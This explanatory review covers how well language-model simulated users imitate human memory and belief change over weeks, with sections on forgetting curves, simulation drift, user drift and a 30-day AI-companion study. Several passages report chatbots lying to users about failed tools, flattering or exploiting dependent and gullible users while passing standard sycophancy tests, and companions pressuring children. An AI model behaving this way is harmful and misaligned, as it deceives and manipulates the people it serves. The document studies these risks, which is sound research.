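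Some projects train on whole conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) has an AI agent complete entire conversations with a learned simulator and rewards the agent for succeeding at the task. If the task is to solve a customer's problem, this reward encourages flattery less than a rating would. The simulator is not updated during training. *UserArena* (2026), a test of simulated shoppers, lists preferences that evolve across sessions among its goals for future work.

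### Can short episodes measure propensity?

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Jacob Steinhardt of the AI research organisation Transluce argues that simulated users do not need to imitate long-term change. He separates the question of whether a given AI behaviour has a given psychological effect on people from the question of how prone a given AI system is to that behaviour. He would answer the first with existing psychology, studies that follow people over time and expert intuition, and the second with simulations. For the second question, a simulated user only has to be similar enough to a person to draw the same behaviour out of the AI, which can happen in a short conversation.

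This is a good division of labour because researchers can still compare chatbots on the same simulated users, and can test a chatbot that hardly anyone uses yet. They also don't have to invent a rule for how preferences change, which was the weakest part of the recommender experiment. Steinhardt agrees that data on long-term effects should probably come from real people.

The argument works best for behaviour that doesn't depend on the user's history. In the booking conversations, the chatbot lied because the tool had failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The same would be true whether the user was in their first week with the chatbot or their fiftieth. A two-turn test could measure how often it lies, and studies of people could show how those lies affect them.

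In the therapy conversations, the chatbot behaved well with independent users and badly with dependent ones. If months of use can make an independent person dependent, the chatbot would then treat that person badly, and a test on new users would miss the change. Standard benchmarks also missed the bad behavior. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

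As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot flatters new users in 10% of its replies and users who have come to rely on it in 40%. Someone gets 20 replies a week for 12 weeks. A test on new users would predict 24 flattering replies, but if the person comes to rely on the chatbot after four weeks, the true number is 72. If flattery is also what made them reliant, then the chatbot's propensity to flatter and the effect of flattery on the user increase each other, and measuring each separately and multiplying will give the wrong answer.

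Researchers may not need longer episodes, because they could start short ones with users who have already changed, as Williams and colleagues did when they wrote dependence into the background notes. This would show how the chatbot tends to treat any kind of user they can describe. They would still need to study real people to learn which states users reach after three months and how many reach them.

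They would also need the simulated version of a changed user to draw out the same behaviour from a chatbot as the real user would, and there is evidence that it might not. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four chatbots, then repeated the experiment with the language model GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users reproduced the people's overall ranking of the chatbots by preference. But the same chatbots were more sycophantic towards simulated users, by 0.41 points on a 10-point scale, and considerably more opinionated. As with the simulated recommender, the simulation reproduced the ranking better than the measurements behind it. Matching people's preference ranking also doesn't guarantee that simulations would rank the chatbots correctly by sycophancy.

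The chatbots' responses to changes in the user are more worrying for Steinhardt's argument. When real people sent more sycophantic messages, the chatbots tended to reply more sycophantically, but when simulated users did so, the replies tended to be less sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues found the same reversal for attempts to build a personal relationship. If using simulated users can reverse the chatbot's response within a few turns, a simulation could suggest that a spiral will correct itself when it would escalate with real people. GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly basic simulator by now, and better ones may not have this fault, but researchers would have to test them.

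Short tests can also miss influence that is spread in small amounts over many sessions. The long-horizon recommender based each selection on everything the user had seen and picked so far. A tester who saw only its first selection for a new user would notice an odd recommendation but could not tell where the user would end up. Similarly, a chatbot does nothing wrong by suggesting one quiet evening at home, but if it makes a similar suggestion every week to someone who is gradually losing touch with friends, the pattern matters more than any single reply. A short episode can measure how often a chatbot makes such suggestions, but testing whether it makes more of them as the person becomes more isolated requires a sequence of sessions.

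Steinhardt would use studies that follow people over time to check that the two answers combine as expected. To catch the problems above, such a study would have to record what the chatbot does each week, as well as how people are doing at the end. If people were doing worse than predicted, researchers could then tell whether the behaviour was more harmful than they thought or the chatbot had started doing more of it.

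## Tests of simulated memory against human memory

In the example of 12 weekly sessions, a chatbot moved someone by 2 points or by 9, depending on retention. A simulated user's retention depends on the memory its designer gives it. Researchers have recently begun to compare simulated memory with human memory, though only over minutes rather than weeks, and have found that ordinary simulated users remember far more than people do.

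### Four kinds of simulator memory

Suppose a chatbot told a simulated accountant, three weeks ago in the simulation's story, that hospitals were desperate for nurses and that she would make a good one. What remains of that conversation depends on where the program stores it. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates memory inside the model from memory that a program stores outside the model and feeds back later. Four forms of memory matter most for simulated users.

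- The context window is the text that a model can read at once, such as its instructions and the transcript. If the old session is still there, the simulated accountant has the chatbot's exact words. Models sometimes overlook part of a long text, but this has nothing to do with how long ago the conversation took place.
- A summary replaces old transcript with a few sentences, usually written by a language model. "She is thinking about nursing" would preserve the effect of the conversation but not the chatbot's part in it. "The chatbot kept bringing up nursing" would do the reverse.
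- A searchable store holds records outside the context window, and a program copies a few of them back in when they seem useful. The chatbot's argument has no effect while it sits in the store, then returns in full if the program retrieves it.
- Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. They hold general knowledge, including a good deal about nursing, and don't change during the simulation, so the conversation leaves no trace in them. In a person, repeated experience can change habits and tastes without leaving any particular memory to retrieve.

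Most simulators rely heavily on the first. *KnowSim* (2026) uses three ordinary simulators for comparison, and even the most elaborate of them never updates its initial profile of what the user knows.

### How generative agents retrieve a memory

The best-known searchable store comes from a simulated village of 25 characters, which Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) describe in *Generative Agents*. The program records each character's experiences as short descriptions, along with the time of each one and the time of its last retrieval. Before a character acts, the program chooses which memories to give the language model:

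1. It scores recency by multiplying 1 by 0.995 for every game hour since the last retrieval.
2. It looks up the importance score, from 1 to 10, that a language model gave the memory when it was new. Buying groceries might score 2, and asking someone on a date 8.
3. It scores relevance by how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation.
4. It rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up with equal weight.
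5. It copies the highest-scoring memories into the context window, as many as will fit.

The model also draws general conclusions, called reflections, from recent memories two or three times per game day. The program stores these reflections like any other memory.

If a memory is not retrieved, its recency score falls to 0.43 after a week and 0.08 after three weeks, but its importance and relevance scores do not fade. When the accountant discusses her career, the nursing argument from three weeks ago might score 0.1 for recency, 0.8 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 1.8. This morning's breakfast might score 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 1.2. The accountant therefore retrieves the argument in full, which resets its recency. An argument that matters to the user may never fade if the subject keeps coming up.

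Park and colleagues wanted believable characters and did not test whether they forget as people do. They had 100 people rank interview answers by believability, and the full design's answers ranked above those from simpler versions and those written by human role-players. But the interviews took place after two game days, when no memory's recency score could have fallen below 0.79, so the test hardly involved forgetting. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use Park and colleagues' scoring scheme.

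### Ten memory tests for people and models

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people and nine language models the same ten memory tests, based where possible on established psychology experiments. Some were simple, such as repeating a list of digits forwards or backwards, or spotting which words had already appeared. In others, participants read a story and retold it, answered questions about a text, or memorised a map and worked out routes from memory.

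The team compared the full distributions of scores because an average might not show that all the simulated users forget the same amount. They used the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average change in one group's scores that would make their distribution match the other group's. They divided this distance by the range of possible scores and subtracted the result from 1, so identical distributions have a similarity of 1. If everyone in one group got 5 out of 10 and everyone in the other got 9, the similarity would be 0.6.

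With plain instructions, most models were close to perfect on most tests, with exceptions mainly among the smaller or older models. All nine could repeat 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88, which gave a similarity of just 0.32. The most capable models did not imitate people better than the rest.

Wang and colleagues told models to behave like a person, then added a reminder that people have limited memory and make mistakes. Neither instruction reliably made the models' memory resemble human memory. The reminder made retellings of stories more human, but on the digit test GPT-5.4 still recalled all 20 digits, and one smaller model recalled only 4.34, fewer than people do. In a test of tracking which city people live in as they move, GPT-5.4 did better when told to imitate someone forgetful.

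The team had more success with their "Compactor", which lets a model write up to four short notes while it can see the material, then takes the material away and makes the model answer from the notes alone. The limit of four comes from a common estimate that people can hold about four chunks of information in mind at once. The table gives average scores for people and two of the models.

| Test | People | GPT-5.4, plain instructions | GPT-5.4, reminded of human limits | GPT-5.4, four notes | Qwen3-8B (reasoning version), four notes |
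|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits repeated | 6.88 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 7 |
| Words recognised before three errors | 34.5 | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 46.6 |
| People matched to cities | 6.79 | 8.84 | 10 | 8.68 | 6.88 |
| Questions on order of events, out of 10 | 7.96 | 9.80 | 9.90 | 8.58 | 7.60 |
| Questions on facts, out of 10 | 7.08 | 10 | 10 | 9.54 | 8.24 |

When limited to four notes, the small Qwen model comes quite close to human performance. GPT-5.4 still remembers more digits than people do and now recognises fewer words, and Claude Opus 4.6 repeated all 20 digits even from its notes. The limit is on the number of notes, and a capable model can evidently fit a lot into four.

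Showing GPT-5.4 the full results of five real participants also made its scores more like people's, but only if the results came from the same test. Results from the word test did not improve its imitation of people on the digit test, although both involve short-term memory. This suggests that showing a simulator how people forget over minutes may not teach it to forget as they do over weeks.

### Which things people forget

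A simulator can forget as much as people do but make different errors. When people got a list of digits wrong, 55% of their answers had the right length, compared with 87% for models reminded of human limits, because these models tended to repeat the whole list with a digit or two changed in the middle. Models using the four notes often gave the beginning of the list and left out the rest. Wang and colleagues consider both patterns unusual in people.

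They also tested whether a more forgetful simulator would be more useful to a teacher. They wrote ten fictional biographies in four versions: one in simple language, one in harder language, one that repeated the key facts and one padded with irrelevant details. A hundred people each read one text for three minutes and then answered ten questions from memory. The simulator had to predict which of two texts people would remember better. The best simulator, a small Llama model with four notes, was right about 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Other models gained less or nothing. The human results are also uncertain, because 100 readers spread over 40 texts leaves only two or three readers per text.

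A larger follow-up from the same group confirms that the amount of forgetting is the easier part to simulate. In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026) played 201 adults short recordings about invented things, such as a fruit called the mirelon, and questioned them immediately afterwards. People answered 46.7% of the questions exactly right. Restating each fact raised their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, and adding a passage about a similar fruit lowered it by 5.2 points.

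Leong and colleagues then tested 27 models, some much newer than GPT-5.4, with several kinds of limited memory. In one, from Balog and Bakken's *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), the model picks a few facts to keep before it answers. Some versions matched people's overall accuracy and the size of both effects. But a version that kept four facts at random matched them as well as any other, so a model can match people on these measures without anything much like human memory.

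No version closely matched people in which questions it found hard. Question difficulty correlated at 0.94 between two random groups of the human participants, but the highest correlation with people in the team's breakdown by model and memory design was 0.58. The main reason is that people misremember. They chose at least one false statement in 28.7% of their answers, and the passage about a similar fruit made them do so more often. Except for the smallest, the models rarely chose false statements and instead missed true ones. So after a conversation about nursing, a person might believe that the chatbot recommended a college it had only mentioned, while a simulated user would be more likely to forget the college.

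### From one hour to three weeks

Wang and colleagues' participants did all ten tests in one session of at most an hour. Leong and colleagues caution that their own results may not hold for longer delays or for conversations. Neither experiment therefore estimates retention per week, which is *r* in the model of weekly sessions.

A simulated memory that seems human within an hour could differ greatly from human memory after three months. The limit of four chunks describes how much people can hold in mind at once, not how much they remember over time. Someone who can barely hold seven digits in mind may still remember a remark from a job interview 20 years ago. A simulated user with only four notes for 12 weekly sessions would have to overwrite nearly everything, and would probably forget far more than a person.

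For influence over weeks, a simulator needs a forgetting curve measured in days. Some programs have one, but their designers chose its shape. *FadeMem* (2026), a memory system intended to make AI agents more efficient, uses the formula

strength after *t* days = starting strength × exp(−λ*t*^β)

where λ sets the speed of forgetting and is lower for important memories. The exponent β is 0.8 for long-term memories and 1.2 for short-term ones, values meant to resemble human memory. *GATSim* (2025), which simulates how people travel around a city, multiplies a memory's recency by either 0.90 or 0.95 per day. After 30 days, the first setting leaves 0.04 and the second 0.21. The paper recommends both, for different purposes, so a designer could make a month-old conversation count five times as much by changing one number.

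Flashcard programs come closer to what is needed because they predict when a learner will forget a card, and researchers can check those predictions against large records of real reviews. *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition* (2026) compares two models that make such predictions. No one seems to have built a simulated user around a forgetting curve fitted to review records. Even then, the curve might not apply to ordinary conversation, because a person chatting about a career usually isn't trying to remember what was said, as a learner reviewing vocabulary is.

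### Why perfect memory can raise or lower influence

A simulated user with perfect memory can be too easy to influence. If a chatbot gives an accountant one reason to become a nurse in each of five weekly sessions, a simulated accountant will remember all five in the last session, but a real one might remember only one or two. The simulation would then overstate the combined effect of the arguments.

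But the simulated accountant also remembers every reason against the idea, and remembers that the chatbot keeps pushing it. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly people lose the protection a warning gives them. In one of their five experiments, people read a warning about misleading claims on climate science, then saw such a claim either immediately, about 8 days later or about 29 days later. The warning's effect was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29, so 38% of it remained after a month. Across the experiments, how much people remembered of the warning was the best predictor of how long it protected them. A simulated user with the warning still in its context window would presumably resist the claim as well on day 29 as on the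 first day, which would make the claim look less dangerous than it is.

People can also remember a claim but forget the reason to doubt it. In the "sleeper effect", a message from an untrustworthy source persuades people more after a delay than it did at first. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) reviewed the research and found that this happens mainly when both the arguments and the reason for doubt made a strong first impression. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) explains that the message and the reason to disbelieve it become separated in memory. If a chatbot recommends a nursing college and discloses that the college paid for the recommendation, a transcript permanently keeps the disclosure with the recommendation, but a person may later remember only that the college is supposed to be excellent.

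### Forgetting an argument but keeping the attitude

All this concerns what people can recall, but an attitude can outlast the memory of how it arose. In *Remembering and Voting*, Coronel and colleagues (2012) found that people with profound amnesia consistently voted for candidates who shared their political views, even though they could not remember any candidate's positions. In *Voting without Remembering* (2014), Coronel suggests that people may keep their emotional response to a candidate after forgetting the policies that prompted it.

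There is similar evidence over weeks. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* (2013) describes an experiment in which patients with amnesia saw two men's faces, one paired with a story of good deeds and the other with a story of cruelty. Up to 20 days later, the patients' feelings about the men had outlasted their memory of the stories. People without amnesia also often form an impression as they go along and keep it without the details.

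*Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (2017), however, argues that people come to value an option more after choosing it only if they remember the choice. An earlier study found the same change in people with amnesia who had forgotten their choices, but the paper attributes that result to a statistical artefact. The accountant may go on admiring nurses after forgetting the conversation that led her to admire them, but if she came to prefer a course because she chose it, that preference might fade as she forgets the choice.

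Most simulators don't store an attitude separately from the argument that produced it, because the attitude is only whatever the model writes after reading the argument. As a result, making memory more realistic can make estimates of lasting influence less accurate. Suppose that after a month people remember 20% of a chatbot's arguments but keep 80% of the change in attitude. A simulator that also forgets 80% of the arguments may lose most of the attitude change with them, and so understate lasting influence more than a simulator that forgets nothing. The reflections in generative agents could partly solve this, since the program could store "nursing would suit me" separately from the argument and let it fade more slowly, at a rate estimated from real people.

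## Tests of simulated belief change against human belief change

A realistic forgetting curve is only useful if the simulated user's opinion changed realistically to begin with. Researchers have tested this by showing people and language models the same arguments and comparing how their opinions change. Several models roughly match the average human change over a single step, provided they start from people's real opinions. They are much worse at predicting who will change their mind, by how much and why. Errors that hardly matter in one step can also grow when a simulation repeats it.

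### Matching each person with a model

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made an unusually direct comparison of simulated and human belief change in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, people rated their agreement with a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), then read three comments from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. Some people got two comments in favour and one against, some got the reverse, and some got fairly neutral ones. They then rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

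The team had six language models play each participant. The prompt contained the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting rating, along with the same three comments. The model had to produce the second rating and the ranking. In the table, "lean" is the person's final rating minus the model's, averaged over all 1,173 cases, and "typical error" is the average size of that difference, ignoring its sign.

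| Model | Lean | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Only Llama had a statistically clear lean, and it was small, at about an eighth of a point. A model with a small lean can still be inaccurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 Mini, for example, had the smallest lean but the second-largest typical error. People's average shift on basic income was about 0.4 points, so every model's typical error about an individual was larger than the average change it was supposed to simulate. The models may also have seen the Reddit comments and other users' reactions to them in training, which would make them look better at this task than they are.

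### Starting opinions

All six models failed when they also had to supply the starting opinions, using demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic. They produced too few strong opinions, and the second ratings they based on these differed clearly from people's. When a model had the real starting opinion, removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. This fits the human data, in which hardly any of those details predicted which participants would change their minds.

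Designers of simulated users often write a persona with an age, a job and a personality, and leave the model to fill in the opinions. If an accountant's persona doesn't mention what she thinks of nursing, the model has to invent a view for her, and any change the chatbot causes starts from that invented view.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when 12 models played 341 participants from an earlier experiment on immigration and on oil and fuel. The best model's starting ratings correlated at only 0.31 with those of the people it was playing. Most of the models that answer without reasoning first favoured the middle of the scale, while those that reason first favoured strong disagreement. By contrast, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic survey respondents exaggerate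 the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Researchers therefore can't fix simulated opinions with one simple correction, such as making them all a bit stronger.

### How people and models change their minds

Even with the right starting opinions, the models in Pohl and colleagues' experiment put too many people in the neutral position after they had read the comments and, with minor exceptions, too few at the extremes. A chatbot will seldom push a simulated user like this into a firm conviction, one of the outcomes that researchers on AI influence most want to detect.

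People were also far more likely than the models to keep exactly the same rating, but those who changed their rating tended to change it by more. The average size of the change was only slightly larger in the models, so someone who looked only at that average might think the models matched people well.

The models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. The average agreement between their rankings and those of the people they were playing was between −0.04 and 0.02, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking, −1 the reverse and 0 no relationship. People disagreed widely about which comments were best, while each model kept favouring the same ones, whoever it was playing. In the memory tests, models could likewise match how much people remembered without matching which questions they found hard. A chatbot that learns to persuade simulated users by trial and error may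 learn to use arguments that do not persuade real people. But Pohl and colleagues leave open whether the comments a model ranks highest are the ones that change its rating.

Other experiments suggest that models are too easily swayed. Proma and colleagues showed participants how other people had rated a statement, then let them revise their own rating. They measured conformity as the correlation between how far participants moved their ratings and how far their first ratings had been from the others'. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55. Pohl and colleagues also cite an advice-taking experiment in which models adjusted their estimates towards the advice much more readily than people did.

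Simulated users can also change their answers too little, particularly about facts. Mentioning an irrelevant number first can distort people's guesses. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried this with a question about how many countries there are in Africa. The number barely affected the models' answers, and three of the models gave the correct answer of 54 more than 90% of the time. A simulator may therefore overstate how easily a chatbot can change someone's view of basic income and understate how easily it can mislead them about geography.

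### Simulation drift

In a longer simulation, each round starts from the opinion that the last round produced. The models' accuracy depended on the real starting opinion, which is available only in the first round. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting risk "simulation drift", in which each update starts from a less realistic opinion than the one before and so becomes less accurate too. They infer this risk from single updates and did not measure it over many rounds.

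A simulator could pass a one-round test and still fail over 30 rounds. Suppose, as an invented example, that in each round a real person has a 1% chance of moving 20 points towards the chatbot's view on a 100-point scale, while a simulated user has a 20% chance of moving 1 point.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement after 1 round | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Average movement after 30 rounds | 6 points | 6 points |
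| Have not moved at all after 30 rounds | 74% | 0.1% |
| Have moved 10 points or more after 30 rounds | 26% | 6% |

The averages match throughout, but nearly every simulated user has changed their belief, while about three quarters of the real people have not. If someone needs to shift by 10 points before applying for a nursing course, the simulation also understates the number of applications by a factor of four. Frequent small updates can therefore make a chatbot look more or less influential, depending on whether researchers count everyone who shifted or only those who shifted a lot.

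Here each round's movement doesn't depend on the person's current opinion, but the pull towards neutral does depend on it. If a simulated user starts at 90 and moves 3% of the way to the midpoint of 50 in every round, they lose 1.2 points in the first round, which a test would hardly detect, but are down to 66 after 30 rounds. The simulator is then predicting how a lukewarm person would respond to the next argument, when the real person might still be a firm believer at 90.

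Drift can be less severe than this. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go up or down, the typical total after 30 rounds is about 5.5 times the error in one round, rather than 30 times. A designer can also limit drift by keeping the original opinion in the prompt, as in ordinary user simulations with fixed instructions, but this may hold back changes that a real person would make.

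### Six simulated workdays

People's opinions and moods also change from day to day in response to events. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) tested whether models can reproduce this with 300 synthetic employees over six workdays. Vaid and Whillans drew each employee's personality from published statistics and used one language model to write an account of each employee's day. They then asked other models to read the account as that employee and rate four things at 5:30 pm: engagement with work, creativity, trust in the team and how safe it felt to take risks with colleagues. Of the 36 models tested, 34 produced complete results.

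The models usually got the direction of effects right. On average, they did so for 84.3% of the links between personality and average ratings, such as more conscientious employees being more engaged, and for 72.6% of the links between a day's events and that day's ratings.

However, the daily links were far too weak in the simulations. If an employee's engagement drops on days when her workload is high, the two are negatively correlated within that person. In published research on people, within-person correlations of this kind range from 0.20 to 0.70 in size, so the day's events account for between 4% and 49% of the variation. In the simulations, the correlations were around 0.05, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation. Changing the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the ratings did not raise them.

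The amount of daily variation was much closer to reality. For 26 of the 34 models, the split between lasting differences among employees and daily changes within each employee matched the human figures. The size of the daily changes was off by a factor of 1.04 in the best model and about 1.5 in the worst. But the prompt had given the models each employee's usual rating and typical range, so it's not surprising that many came close. Their simulated daily changes were plausible in size but had little to do with what had happened to the employees.

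The design may explain part of the problem. One model wrote the account of each day and another rated it, and each could have weakened the signal. Most of the variation in the four ratings also comes from lasting differences between people, which leaves little for daily events to explain. When Vaid and Whillans switched to exhaustion, fatigue and absorption in one's work, which change more from day to day, the correlations were roughly three times those in a similar test of the original four, but they still didn't exceed 0.08. The comparison also relied on published averages, because no real employees had lived through the same six days.

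These results are consistent with the finding that models change their opinions too readily, because the models made small, safe adjustments in both cases. They shifted slightly after three Reddit comments, when many people wouldn't have moved at all, and after a terrible day at work, when a person would have moved a lot. Making simulated users less responsive to correct the first error would therefore make the second one worse.

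The benchmark also provides little evidence about how effects build up. The rating prompt contained the employee's portrait and that day's account but none of the earlier ratings, so a loss of trust on Tuesday could affect Wednesday's rating only if Wednesday's account mentioned it. How strongly one day's state depends on the previous day's is a daily counterpart of retention, but Vaid and Whillans acknowledge that six days are too few to estimate it.

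Telling a model the date may not help much either. Zhang and Ma had models play people who had answered surveys at several points in the COVID-19 pandemic. Adding the date, or a description of events at the time, hardly changed how accurately most models predicted people's answers. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy, for example, stayed between 76.5% and 77.0%. The models usually recognised the date and events in the prompt, but this information made little difference to their answers.

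### When the chatbot changes who the simulated user is

Simulated people can differ between the groups that an experiment compares, even when the same persona talks to two different chatbots, so the experiment is not the ideal randomised trial it appears to be. A short persona leaves most of a person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from all the text it has processed, including what the chatbot says. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "user drift". It is different from simulation drift, which builds up from round to round.

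In one example, a model simulates a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model may start to play a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, so the model may play someone who rarely exercises. If the second simulated man is more satisfied, that may be because he is easier to please, rather than because the coaching was better.

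In a real trial, random assignment ensures that both coaches get the same mix of people, apart from chance. If *x* stands for a type of person and *a* for the coach, the average satisfaction with each coach is

real trial: the sum over *x* of (satisfaction of type *x* with coach *a*) × P(*x*)

simulation: the sum over *x* of (satisfaction of type *x* with coach *a*) × P(*x* given *a*)

The only difference is that the share of each type can depend on the coach in the simulation. Suppose athletes rate any coach 6 out of 10 and everyone else rates any coach 8, so the choice of coach makes no difference. If the model plays an athlete 70% of the time with the technical coach and 30% of the time with the general one, the technical coach averages 6.6 and the general coach averages 7.4. The general coach appears 0.8 points better, and simulating more conversations would make researchers more confident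 in this false result.

To detect user drift, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about things the treatment cannot have changed, which statisticians call negative control outcomes. For example, a health coach cannot change whether a man competed in sport at school. The researchers compare the two groups' answers using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares for each answer. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other competed at school, the distance is 0.4. In a real trial it would be close to zero, though rarely exactly zero in a small sample.

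The experiments used six models. In one, simulated people read a leading statement before answering a political survey question. In others, they spent several turns discussing a book or film with a chatbot instructed to praise or criticize it. The control questions covered race, citizenship, political party and whether the person had already heard of the book, among other things. Many of the models gave noticeably different answers in the two groups. In the film test, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little drift, perhaps because they are worse at inferring what sort of person would have the conversation.

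The researchers try to reduce this drift by describing the simulated person in more detail. They ask simulated users in both groups for further details, pick one of the answers at random, add it to the persona for both groups and run the experiment again. They repeat this until the control answers are similar enough. Details closely related to the experiment's subject usually reduced the drift, but in the survey test, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made it worse for several models. The estimated treatment effect also changed over the first few repetitions and then settled, which suggests that the original estimates were partly due to user drift. The method barely worked for one model in the conversations, and it can't guarantee that no drift remains.

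User drift makes apparent preference change especially hard to interpret. Suppose a simulated accountant talks for 20 turns with a chatbot that is enthusiastic about nursing, and ends up wanting to be a nurse. The chatbot may have changed her mind, or the model simulating her may have begun to portray her as someone who was always the caring type. Asking her whether she volunteered at a hospital as a teenager would help to distinguish these. Good control questions are harder to find for longer simulated periods, because a year of daily conversations might change someone's political party, while a five-minute chat about a novel shouldn't.

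### Predicting one-off experiments

Models have a much better record at predicting the average results of survey experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 experiments on nationally representative samples in the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of people who had and had not seen each message, then used the difference between the two groups' answers as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

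GPT-4 did well even on studies that were not public before its training data ended, so memorisation can't explain the whole result. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, explains that newer models are harder to test because they were trained on more of the published studies and may search the web for the rest.

GPT-4's main weakness was overestimating the size of the effects by a factor of about two, according to the economist Steve Bickley. The correlation was also lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. Models can also forecast without simulating anyone. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), models given researchers' plans for economic experiments predicted 3,068 results from 39 papers with small errors, and their stated margins of uncertainty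 were about right.

This success is compatible with the failures at the individual level because averaging over thousands of people removes many individual errors. Simulation may therefore be a good way to choose which of ten chatbot messages to test on people first, but it is less promising for finding out who is vulnerable to a message. *The AI interviewer* recounts that when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, they recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, such as flattery that works on lonely users but not on others. The chatbots that learned to target gullible simulated users exploited this kind of difference between users.

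Researchers also can't pick a good simulator just by checking that its answers look realistic. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compares prompts by how closely their simulated answers match real people's and how accurately they predict a treatment's effect. Prompts with similar realism could differ greatly in accuracy, and choosing the most realistic prompt made the predicted effects less accurate.

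A good prediction of a one-off effect supplies only the first number in the model of weekly sessions. If GPT-4's predictions are always twice the real effect, researchers can halve them, and the error would cancel out when they calculate retention. But answers collected soon after a message give no reason to expect the same doubling a month later, or after the twelfth message.

### What larger models would improve

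Many of these faults might disappear as models improve. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 85 small models, trained on the same kind of text with different amounts of computation, and 35 larger ones with up to 70 billion parameters. The models predicted answers to a worldwide survey of values, people's choices in psychology experiments, and how Americans' lives would turn out. Performance improved steadily with more computation in all three areas.

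Improvement was fastest for most of the opinion and behaviour tasks. In one learning experiment, the best model predicted 72% of people's choices, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 40 times more computation would raise this to 90%. For about a third of the behaviour tasks, however, there was little sign that more computation would make predictions more accurate. Several of these tasks involved risky choices or large differences between individuals.

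Models also improved slowly at predicting people's lives. They had to predict a person's 2019 answers to a survey that had followed the same Americans since 1986, using that person's answers from 2011 and earlier. The best model was right 65% of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times the computation, and that accuracy would level off at about 77% however large the models became.

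These projections extend far beyond the range of the controlled experiments, and they cover only multiple-choice questions and models that have not been trained to act as assistants. Today's reasoning models could do better than the trend suggests. Evidence from the other tests is mixed. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models made smaller errors in Pohl and colleagues' experiment, but Vaid and Whillans found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how realistically its ratings varied from day to day.

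Simulating three months with a chatbot may be considerably easier than predicting someone's answers eight years ahead, because eight years leave time for divorces, illnesses and new jobs that no model could foresee. But to measure the chatbot's influence, a simulation must predict both the person's later answers and what those answers would have been without the chatbot, while a forecast only has to predict the later answers.

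## Simulations that claim to cover weeks or months

Some researchers simulate a month or more of a user's life instead of a single conversation. They then need a way to change the user from one simulated day to the next. In the largest such study of AI companions, a language model makes these changes within limits the researchers wrote. Other simulations change the user on a schedule, and a few draw on records of real people.

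### Thirty simulated days with an AI companion

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, tested six language models as companions for simulated children, teenagers and young adults. Their framework, Theater-Stage-Judge, has three parts:

- Theater supplies the material, including the personas, the companion's character, templates for daily events and a memory of earlier days.
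- Stage runs the simulated user. One language model plays the user and talks to the companion for up to seven turns a day. Another, called the director, updates the user's psychological state at the end of each day.
- Judge is a third model, GPT-4.1, which reads each day's dialogue and scores the companion's behaviour from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). A companion that tells a small child it will starve unless the child charges it scores 0. One that gently explains that it is a robot and runs on electricity scores 3.

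The team defined six risks for each of four age groups between ages 3 and 29. For each risk, they wrote three personas, with high, moderate and low psychological vulnerability. They tested six companions with every persona, which made 432 trials of 30 simulated days each, or 12,960 simulated days in total.

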